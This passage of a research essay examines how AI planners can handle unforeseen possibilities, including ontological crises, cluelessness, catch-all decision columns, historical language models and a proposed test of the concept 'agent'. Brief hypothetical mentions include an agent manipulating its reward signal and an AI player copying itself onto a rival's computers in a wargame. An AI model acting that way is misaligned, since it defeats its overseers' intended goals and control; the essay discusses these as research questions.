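The two cases start with the same numbers but need different treatment. If we treated the coin like the singer, the probability of heads would fall to 0.4, and a fair coin would favour tails because of the picture on it. We also can't apply the rule to everything on the original list, which included both "tails" and "lion" at 0.5. To keep both equal to heads, we would have to give Stonehenge a probability of zero.

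We judge the coin example correctly because we know the engraving doesn't affect how a coin lands, but the probabilities don't include this knowledge. Mahtani adds that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A stranger visiting what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend of the household would be astonished. She suggests these attitudes help determine how the probabilities should change.

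That is plausible for tenants and coins, but Mahtani does not try to extend it to radically new concepts, which matter most here. Nobody in 1859 had a hidden attitude to curved spacetime from which they could have worked out how to adjust their other beliefs.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's examples by proposing that people first work out how the old possibilities fit into the new list, and only then assign probabilities. This would keep someone from treating "tails" and "lion" as the same thing when the new list distinguishes them. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any general rule can determine which beliefs should stay fixed, although the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities can stay the same when the new one is irrelevant to the choice between them. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness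 grows*, says that philosophers still have no satisfactory account of how to make these revisions. Someone who adds "simulator" to a list of AI types should probably reconsider the whole list, including any conclusions that depended on it being complete.

### Goals that depend on an old model

A new model of the world can make an agent's goals unclear as well as change its beliefs. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects. It may now predict the world better but not know which states it should prefer. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is a model of what the world contains.

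One way to avoid the crisis is to state the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which do not change when its model does. AIXI, for example, only tries to maximise the reward it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the room, and the reward is only a stand-in that the agent might learn to manipulate.

He proposes translating the goal instead. His method looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a set of probabilities over the states of the old one. If *U* is the value that the old goal gives to each old state *o*, the value of a new state *n* is

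*U*(*n*) = Σ φ(*o* | *n*) × *U*(*o*).

To find φ, the method also looks for a map in the opposite direction, and chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch between the two models. To measure the mismatch, it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. It does the same starting from the old model, and also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show.

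De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, but sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

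The same map gives a less obvious answer for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the new second position would have a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about 0.5. It is hard to say whether these values are right, because that depends on what the programmers wanted. The middle position is worth nothing if they cared about being one step from the left end, but it is a borderline case if they wanted the agent to stay in the left half of the corridor.

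De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. It also always selects the map with the smallest mismatch, even when every map is bad. For example, if an agent's goal were to reduce the amount of phlogiston in a room, the method would have it reduce whatever in modern chemistry behaves most like phlogiston. It might be better to ask why anyone had wanted less phlogiston.

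De Blanc notes that people face ontological crises too, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, later examined the human version of the problem. Doctors went through something like it when ventilators made it unclear what counted as death, and therefore what their duty to living patients required. A method like de Blanc's would have had nothing to translate, because nobody had written down a value for every possible state of a patient. Doctors had to ask what purpose the duty served. People who want AI to respect "persons" may face the same question if minds can one day copy themselves or merge.

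### Do long-range plans have any support?

If we have not thought of every possibility and even our goals may need translating, it is unclear how anyone can plan for the distant future. Bostrom pointed out that people would have no reason to act if the future were completely unpredictable. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption. He accepts that we can imagine many futures, but thinks we imagine them too vaguely to compare them.

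His target is *impartial altruism*, the aim of doing what is best for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
2. If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no such reason.
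3. We do understand them that coarsely, partly because there are important possibilities we have never thought of.

An example from the same series of posts concerns a project to make AI safer. The project shifts 10 per cent of the probability from a future run by rogue AI to one run by benevolent people. As a side effect, it shifts 1 per cent from rogue AI to malevolent people. Its overall value is

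0.10 × (benevolent − rogue) − 0.01 × (rogue − malevolent).

Suppose we can say only that the first difference is between 1 and 100, and the second is between 1 and 1,000. The result can then be anything from about −10 to +10. DiGiovanni thinks picking one number from this range would be arbitrary. Adding a small certain benefit of 0.1 to both ends wouldn't help, because the range would still include zero.

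DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown effects cancel out just because we have no idea which way they point. Not knowing the direction is different from knowing that the two sides balance exactly, and any new discovery about the future would disturb that balance. This seems right. In the example, a project whose value might be anywhere between −10 and +10 is not the same as one whose value is zero.

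The argument has drawn a lot of criticism, including a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* accepts that questions about the far future are very hard, but calls it a much stronger claim that nobody could form any reasonable expectation about them. *The Train to Arbitraryland* raises the question of when we understand a problem too coarsely to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni draws the line where the best guess starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

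Another critic draws a comparison with chess, where a beginner can have a good reason to make a move, such as defending the king, without knowing what a grandmaster would do. But we trust the advice to defend the king because people have seen it work over millions of games. Nobody has a similar record for advice about the next million years, so the comparison supports DiGiovanni's third premise more than it weakens it.

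DiGiovanni's argument does much less damage to plans with nearer goals. He accepts that people can trust their judgement when they understand the mechanisms involved and have succeeded in similar situations before. For example, a government that wants its power grid to survive an AI-assisted attack next year knows how grids fail and has repaired them before. Even if he is right about the far future, compassion and honesty can still guide what people do, as he says. His argument weakens support for the claim that a policy is best for the whole future. Many plans for AI don't need that claim, although some people defend them as if they did.

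### Choosing with a column missing

In the 1920s Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who is deciding whether to do this and considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. The worst outcome she foresees is wasted effort. She overlooks the possibility that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but some other imported species caused problems.

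Steele and Stefánsson suggest adding a column to the decision table for contingencies that the planner can't yet describe. This catch-all covers a broad class of surprises rather than everything that could happen. They think people should expect surprises when a situation is new or complex, or when similar situations have surprised them before. Releasing a new technology usually meets all these conditions.

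Suppose the conservationist can release the moth everywhere or try it on one island first. The values below are only illustrative.

| Action | If her list is complete | If something else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere | 10 | −60 |
| Try one island first | 6 | −5 |

If she ignores the last column, she should release the moth everywhere. If the probability of a surprise is *p*, releasing it everywhere is worth 10 − 70*p* and the trial is worth 6 − 11*p*. The trial is better whenever *p* is above 4/59, or about 7 per cent. She needs only a reason to think that *p* exceeds this threshold, not an exact value. She also has to guess roughly how bad a surprise would be, and how much of the damage she could prevent by stopping early.

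This shows that caution need not conflict with maximising expected value. It also explains why it can be worth accepting some disadvantage to keep a step reversible. A company can withdraw an AI model that it offers through its own servers if something goes wrong, but it can't take back model weights it has published. *Open-minded updatelessness* applies similar reasoning to AI systems that might commit to a strategy in advance. The earlier such a system commits, the more likely it is to discover too late that it had missed something important.

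Some steps are less reversible than they look. One proposal for cooling the planet is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. People could stop spraying at any time, but after a long programme the warming it had masked would return quickly. Companies and public services can similarly become dependent on an AI system, so that switching it off remains technically possible but becomes very disruptive. Keeping options open can also mean losing the benefits of acting early. DiGiovanni doubts that saving money or doing more research is clearly good for the far future, because even these have side effects.

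A planner can also look for choices that do fairly well under several models. Suppose one policy scores 10 if AI transforms the economy within two years and 0 if the change takes decades, while another scores 7 and 6 in the same two cases. The second policy is at most 3 points worse than the best choice, whereas the first can be 6 points worse. Someone who can't decide between Vinge's expectations and those of Narayanan and Kapoor has a good reason to choose the second policy.

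This works only if the models differ in the right ways. A safety policy that did well against all four types Bostrom described in 2014 could still have failed against a simulator.

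## How to test a framework against something new

Planners who use several frameworks for describing AI want to know how well each would apply to something its makers did not anticipate. Nobody can test that against a superintelligence yet. People have proposed substitutes, but they disagree about what a substitute would have to show.

### What a framework should get right in advance

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists rarely abandon a framework because of one failed prediction, and that they are often right not to. They keep its central claims and change a lesser assumption, as Le Verrier did when he added a planet to explain the orbit of Uranus. Lakatos called a research programme *progressive* if its repairs produced new predictions and some of these came true, and *degenerating* if each repair only explained away the latest failure. Adding Neptune was a good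 repair by this standard, but proposing unseen matter near Mercury was a poor one.

A prediction is most clearly new when it concerns a fact that nobody knew. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. General relativity, by contrast, accounted for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, argued in 1973 that this still counts as a new prediction, because Einstein had not built the theory around that fact. If Zahar is right, people can test a framework for AI on events that have already happened, as long as its makers did not rely on those events.

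Sometimes a theory contradicts what its maker believes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) retells how Einstein found in 1917 that his equations did not allow a universe that contains matter and stays the same size. He added a term to make one possible. In 1929 Edwin Hubble found that the light of distant galaxies is stretched in proportion to their distance, a sign that the universe is expanding. Einstein clearly had not designed his equations to predict this.

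In *Test Near, Apply Far*, a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that people should first try an abstraction on subjects they know well, where they can catch mistakes, and apply it to the far future only if it proves useful on those subjects. His reason was that there are endless ways to divide up the world, and it is easy to make one of them fit a future nobody has seen.

The growth equation d*A*/d*t* = *R* × *A*^φ shows what this rule can uncover. Whether AI research leads to an explosion depends partly on φ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the period studied. For growth to stay constant while *R* rises 18-fold, *A*^(1 − φ) must also rise 18-fold,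 which makes φ about 0.8. But the paper's figures for the whole American economy imply a φ of about −2, because "technology" means something different there. Someone who applied the equation directly to superintelligence might never notice how much φ depends on what counts as technology.

Yudkowsky has defended a different standard, which is whether a theory's few principles connect a great many cases. In conversations that MIRI published in November 2021, he argued that any AI that could solve very hard problems would have to search for plans that bring about results, and that this would make it dangerous by default. Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, asked what this theory had predicted in advance, since successful deep theories usually have a record of such predictions. Yudkowsky defended it as a deep theory that met his standard. Someone who understands thermodynamics can reject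 a design for a perpetual-motion machine without finding the faulty part, and he thought people who understood intelligence equally well could reject many plans for safe AI.

That comparison supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. Engineers trust thermodynamics partly because they could measure the efficiency of steam engines, so it passes Hanson's test. A similar structure is not enough reason to trust a theory of intelligence as much.

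Particle physics offers Yudkowsky better support. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper about how automated systems should decide which discoveries to accept, examines eight cases in which physicists formed a new concept. In four, a theoretical requirement came first and the experiment followed years or decades later. For instance, physicists proposed the charm quark so that certain unwanted reactions would cancel out in their equations. A deep theory can therefore justify a new concept before direct evidence exists. But the physicists also said what experimenters should find. Yudkowsky's claim would be as testable if he specified how to recognise a system that searches for plans, and which problems no other kind of system will solve.

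### Readers who stop in 1930

Frameworks for AI are too new to have much of a record. To get more cases, researchers use historical language models, which are trained only on text from before a known date (the knowledge cutoff), and compare what the models learned with what happened next. Historians already know about events such as the First World War, and ordinary language models are trained on thousands of accounts of them, so hindsight could influence the answers of both.

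Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on English text from before 1931. They used the model to measure the improbability of each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day".

The name for this quantity is *surprisal*. Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to each successive piece of a text gives the probability of the whole. The natural logarithm of that probability, with its sign reversed, is the surprisal in units called nats. Since longer texts have more of it, researchers divide by the length, and they also convert nats to bits:

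bits per byte = nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

An ordinary English letter takes up one byte. A 100-byte description with a surprisal of 100 nats scores 100 / (0.693 × 100), or about 1.44 bits per byte, which means that the model gave each letter a probability of about 0.37 on average. A rise of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less probable.

Talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. If the future got steadily stranger, we would expect surprisal to keep rising. It may have levelled off because newspapers still report elections, wars, deaths and disasters, which a reader from 1930 already has the words to describe.

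Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Surprisal again rose around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while a modern model's remained roughly flat. But the text they scored included the year of each event. A model trained only on text up to 1913 has rarely seen the number 1964, so the date alone would raise its surprisal a little.

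They also asked the models directly whether they knew of an event and when it took place, using 1,744 events that a modern model could describe and date. The best version of TypewriterLM gave fully correct answers for only 6.2 per cent of the events before its cutoff, and talkie for 34.5 per cent. A model that cannot identify and date most events before its cutoff is a poor guide to whether anyone could have foreseen later ones.

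### What the rise in surprisal measures

Some text from after the cutoffs also leaks into the training data, which makes a model look better at anticipating the future than it is. Talkie can name the American president of 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and it has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany, as Levine and colleagues admit. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that a library had catalogued under the year the series began.

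Other flaws make the model look less capable. It is trained on old books transcribed by software that often misreads the scanned pages. In controlled experiments, models trained on such transcripts reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcripts of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

The wording of a test also affects how well a model scores. Luo and colleagues took a test of everyday reasoning, kept only the questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in the prose of an earlier century. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. The subjects and the intended difficulty were the same, so a good part of what looks like an unfamiliar idea may just be an unfamiliar style.

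In *Lüshi-1840*, the most careful study of what surprisal measures, Liu (2026) trained a model on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840. The first attempt went badly. The open collections give no publication dates, so a program dated each book by the first dynasty it found in the opening lines. It assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty.

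After repairing the collection, Liu tested the model on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, which covers the years before and after 1840 in a similar style. The model needed 0.96 times as many bits as a modern one for events up to 1820 and 1.33 times as many for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38. The corresponding factor for other modern models was about 1.00.

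The rise looks like a knowledge cutoff, but models without that cutoff also showed a rise, by factors of 1.09 to 1.20. One of them had been trained on the history that Liu used for the test. To find out what the measure responds to, Liu trained smaller models on different sets of books. Adding court records from after 1820 to the training text reduced the factor from 1.33 to 1.16, and the models with and without them differed only from the 1820s on. Liu concludes that the measure reflects how much of the sources behind the test text a model was trained on, and that the shape of a curve cannot be used to date a model.

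So a rise in surprisal is not by itself evidence that a concept has failed. A better test would compare pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Germany invaded France in 1940" and "France invaded Germany in 1940". Both contain the same words, including the unfamiliar date, so any difference in surprisal would come mostly from the model's predictions about the two countries.

### Can old text lead to a new theory?

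A harder test is whether a model can go beyond the framework of the texts it has read. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a small model on general English text with astronomy removed, and then on works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest*, in which the sun goes round the Earth. Another language model judged 1,680 of the small model's answers. Of these, 5.7 per cent described the Earth as moving, but the surrounding text was usually nonsense. One answer about the seasons, for example, goes from Saturn's retreat to the north to the Earth turning on its axis.

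This is weak evidence that anything like Copernicus's idea can arise from Ptolemy's. Answers from the model not yet trained on any ancient astronomy mentioned the Earth's motion more often, 8.3 per cent of the time. The general text also included fairly recent books, and keyword filters may not have removed every trace of modern astronomy from them.

De Bernardis learned more by training a larger modern model on the same ancient texts. The share of its answers that used premodern machinery, such as celestial spheres, rose from 31 to 65 per cent, and the share that put the Earth at the centre rose from 8 to 16 per cent. But among the premodern answers, the proportion with the Earth at the centre hardly changed, going from 24.3 to 23.5 per cent. The training made the model use the old vocabulary more often, but no more likely to apply the old theory when it did. A modern model's imitation of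 a thinker from 1500 is therefore not evidence of what such a thinker could have worked out.

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model trained on everything known by 1911 could discover general relativity. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a similar attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, was that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it, and most of its other answers failed.

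The success and the failures are all weak evidence. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which already contains a central idea of general relativity, so even a correct answer would have been partly Einstein's work. The models are also small. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters, according to its description. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard version of the pre-1900 model was trained on some later text.

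Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a language model could probably derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of forming them, because a system that learns from patterns would have too few observations pointing to them. He recommends models that can also simulate a physical world. The limit he proposes resembles Lerchner's abstraction barrier, and small historical models are too weak to confirm it.

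The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it came up with a different wrong law for each, 张 reports. But in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions.

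Invented worlds avoid the problem of leaks because nobody has written about their laws. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends using them alongside historical tests. It suggests that if a system succeeds at both but still finds no new physics, we would have reason to suspect that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test. But whoever designs an invented world already has the concepts that describe it, so this kind of test can show only that a system reaches concepts it was not given, not that it reaches concepts people lack.

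### When the names come off

Historical episodes are convenient test cases because their outcomes are well known, but this also makes them flawed tests. An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an experiment with a 20-billion-parameter language model. In each trial, the model was given two rival accounts of some evidence and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing description. Three of the five episodes were historical, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether, and the researchers made up the other two. In some trials, they replaced every name with a neutral symbol.

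| Episode | Correct with names | Correct in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The model still did well on the relativity episode when it was disguised, because the formula, with the square root of 1 − *v*², is recognisable whatever letters are used. Without that episode, the disguised score falls to 35 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it were remembering the episodes rather than judging them.

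Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's score fell from 83 to 25 per cent on the two invented episodes, which had no history for it to remember. The ordinary words may have contained hints that the neutral symbols removed. The experiment covered only five episodes and one model, so it is more a warning about method than a finding about AI. The warning also applies to people, since anyone who explains how easily they would have sided with Einstein already knows how the debate turned out.

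### Three results that are easy to confuse

If a reader from the past can't make sense of something that came later, there are at least three possible explanations, and only two of them count against the reader's concepts.

| Result | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The reader did not predict it. | In 1930, the abdication of Edward VIII six years later | Compare its surprisal with that of a similar event that did not happen. |
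| Nobody could state it in the reader's terms. | In modern chemistry, what Priestley meant by "dephlogisticated" | Write the best description possible in those terms, and see whether another reader can use it on new cases. |
| The reader could not learn it from examples. | In 1930, how to write a computer program | Give some examples and test the reader on others. |

Edward's abdication surprised nearly everyone, but people could describe it with the words "king" and "abdicate" without revising what they meant. Most events in the surprisal tests are probably of this kind.

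It is harder to show that nobody could *state* something. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese language model that explained the internet in the language of Qing officials setting manufacturing quotas, artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin through the rules for ritual jade. The grammar was flawless, but the explanations were all wrong. However, these words were presumably absent from the model's training data, so the result does not show whether Classical Chinese could express what they mean. A bilingual writer might describe the internet in Classical Chinese as many calculating machines that are joined by wires and can each pass on a letter. If a reader who had only that description could work out that letters still arrive after someone cuts one wire, Classical Chinese would have been adequate to express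 the idea.

Levine and colleagues tested directly for the last kind of result. They gave a standard test of Python programming to models trained only on text from before 1931, with a few sample programs in the prompt and a hundred attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the web, but they solved some problems, always with a single line or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

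That is a modest achievement, but the model's training text contained nothing about digital computers, and larger versions are slowly improving. A failure to learn is therefore hard to interpret unless a modern model of the same size succeeds with the same examples. Even then, the cause might be smudged pages in the training data rather than the concepts of 1930.

People who plan for AI also need a different response to each of the three results. If they cannot predict what an AI system does, they have reason to hedge. If nobody can describe what it does in existing terms, someone has to coin new ones. If people cannot learn the concept even from many examples, new terms will not help, and planners would have to rely on checks that don't require understanding it.

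### A trial of the concept "agent"

These experiments suggest a way to test a concept in current use. "Agent" is a good candidate because laboratories, lawyers and forecasters all use it. The test has to focus on one of the concept's uses, in this case predicting what an AI system will do when something blocks its usual way of finishing a task.

The people running the trial first list what the concept presupposes. Each presupposition needs a test, and they have to write down in advance what would count as failure. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a study that uses invented physical worlds, follows this practice by locking dated plans and publishing them with the raw answers. The thresholds below are only illustrative, and it matters more that nobody can change them afterwards.

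| What "agent" presupposes | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps its goal when circumstances change. | Block the usual route to the result. | It looks for another route in fewer than half the trials. |
| The goal belongs to the system and not to the wording. | Give the same task in two different tones. | It works towards different results in more than a fifth of the pairs. |
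| Observers can tell where one agent ends and another begins. | Run three copies that share their notes. | Judges disagree about how many agents there are in more than a third of the cases. |

The next step is to try the tests on borderline cases before using them on AI. A company that loses a supplier finds another, so it passes the first test. A thermostat keeps switching on a broken boiler, so it fails. Both results seem right. But a river also passes, since the water takes another route to the sea when someone builds a dam, and calling a river an agent wouldn't help anyone predict much. The test therefore needs a stricter condition, for example that the system sometimes moves away from the result in order to reach it later, as a person does when climbing a hill to get to the sea. A river doesn't do this, so it would fail.

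The river is what scientists call a null control, a case that a good test should reject. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example of why such cases are necessary. Researchers who simplify a complicated system often check whether the simplified version predicts its own future. A version that replaces every state with zero does so perfectly, because zero stays zero. It passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems while describing nothing about them. Another test, which checked whether the simplified version preserved quantities chosen beforehand, rejected it every time. The concept "agent" could pass a test in the same empty way if people counted whatever a system ends up doing as its goal.

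Invented cases can test a framework further than existing ones. The people running the trial might write instructions for a system that copies itself halfway through a task, or one whose notes someone has merged with a rival's. They should also remove product names and words like "autonomous" from the descriptions that forecasters and judges read, because a verdict that changes without these labels was based on the labels and not on the system.

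A concept can pass all these tests and still be worse than an alternative, so the trial also needs forecasts of the same cases from a rival framework. One rival to "agent" is the idea that a model plays a character. Suppose a system has to produce a sales report but can't connect to the database. The instructions describe the system as a tireless fixer in ten trials and as a cautious clerk in ten others. Because the task is always the same, the agent framework gives a probability of 0.9 that the system will look for a workaround in each trial. The character framework gives 0.9 for the fixer and 0.3 for the clerk. Suppose the system then looks for a workaround in nine of the fixer trials and three of the clerk trials.

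Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the average of

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who knew nothing and always said 0.5 would score 0.25. The character framework scores 0.15. The agent framework scores 0.33, which is worse than knowing nothing.

A defender of "agent" could reply that the word "cautious" gave the system a second goal, to avoid trouble. This may well be true, but Lakatos wanted people to check this kind of repair. If the system has this goal, it should avoid trouble in other tasks too, perhaps by refusing to delete old files without permission. The defender can justify the repair by predicting this behavior before anyone runs the new trials. If the defender explains each surprising result by adding another goal and makes no new predictions, the framework is degenerating.

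Finally, outsiders should choose some of the cases and score all of them. *The Einstein Test*, a proposal for testing whether AI can rediscover past breakthroughs, requires developers to submit their system before an expert committee picks the breakthrough, so nobody can tailor the system to it. Similarly, the supporters of each framework would submit their forecasting method before the outsiders choose their cases. Two judges who did not know which framework each forecast came from would then decide separately what the AI system had done.

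The judges' disagreements are also results. Suppose the system stops trying the database and emails a colleague, who writes the report. One judge records that the system found another route, and the other records that it gave up. Nobody can say what the forecasts predicted in this case, so it does not show that they were wrong. As with past forecasts about AI, many such cases would point to a flaw in the concept. Here, "agent" would need a clearer boundary between what a system does and what it gets others to do.

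### What scenario exercises add

The procedure can only test presuppositions that somebody has noticed. People often notice more of them by acting out a situation than by reasoning about it. In a *scenario exercise*, participants play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and respond to each other's moves while an umpire decides what happens. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 such exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*.

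Suppose the player who represents an AI system announces that it has copied itself onto a rival's computers. The umpire must then decide whether the copies get one turn or two, whether they share what they learn, and whether a treaty that one of them accepted binds the other. Whoever wrote the rules assumed that each player stands for a single agent, and may not have noticed this until the umpire had to rule. Such an exercise can add a presupposition to the list and an invented case to the trial.

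A wargame cannot show how well a framework describes transformative AI. The players and the umpire have the same concepts as everyone else, so the game cannot surprise them in the way the world can. If the AI system in the game behaves like an agent, that may be because a person was playing it.

Vivid stories also seem more probable than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and another estimated the probability that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can never be more probable together than either is alone. A scenario with ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before, has an 11 per cent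 chance of happening as written. Organisers of a game would therefore do better to record what the players argued about with the umpire than who won.
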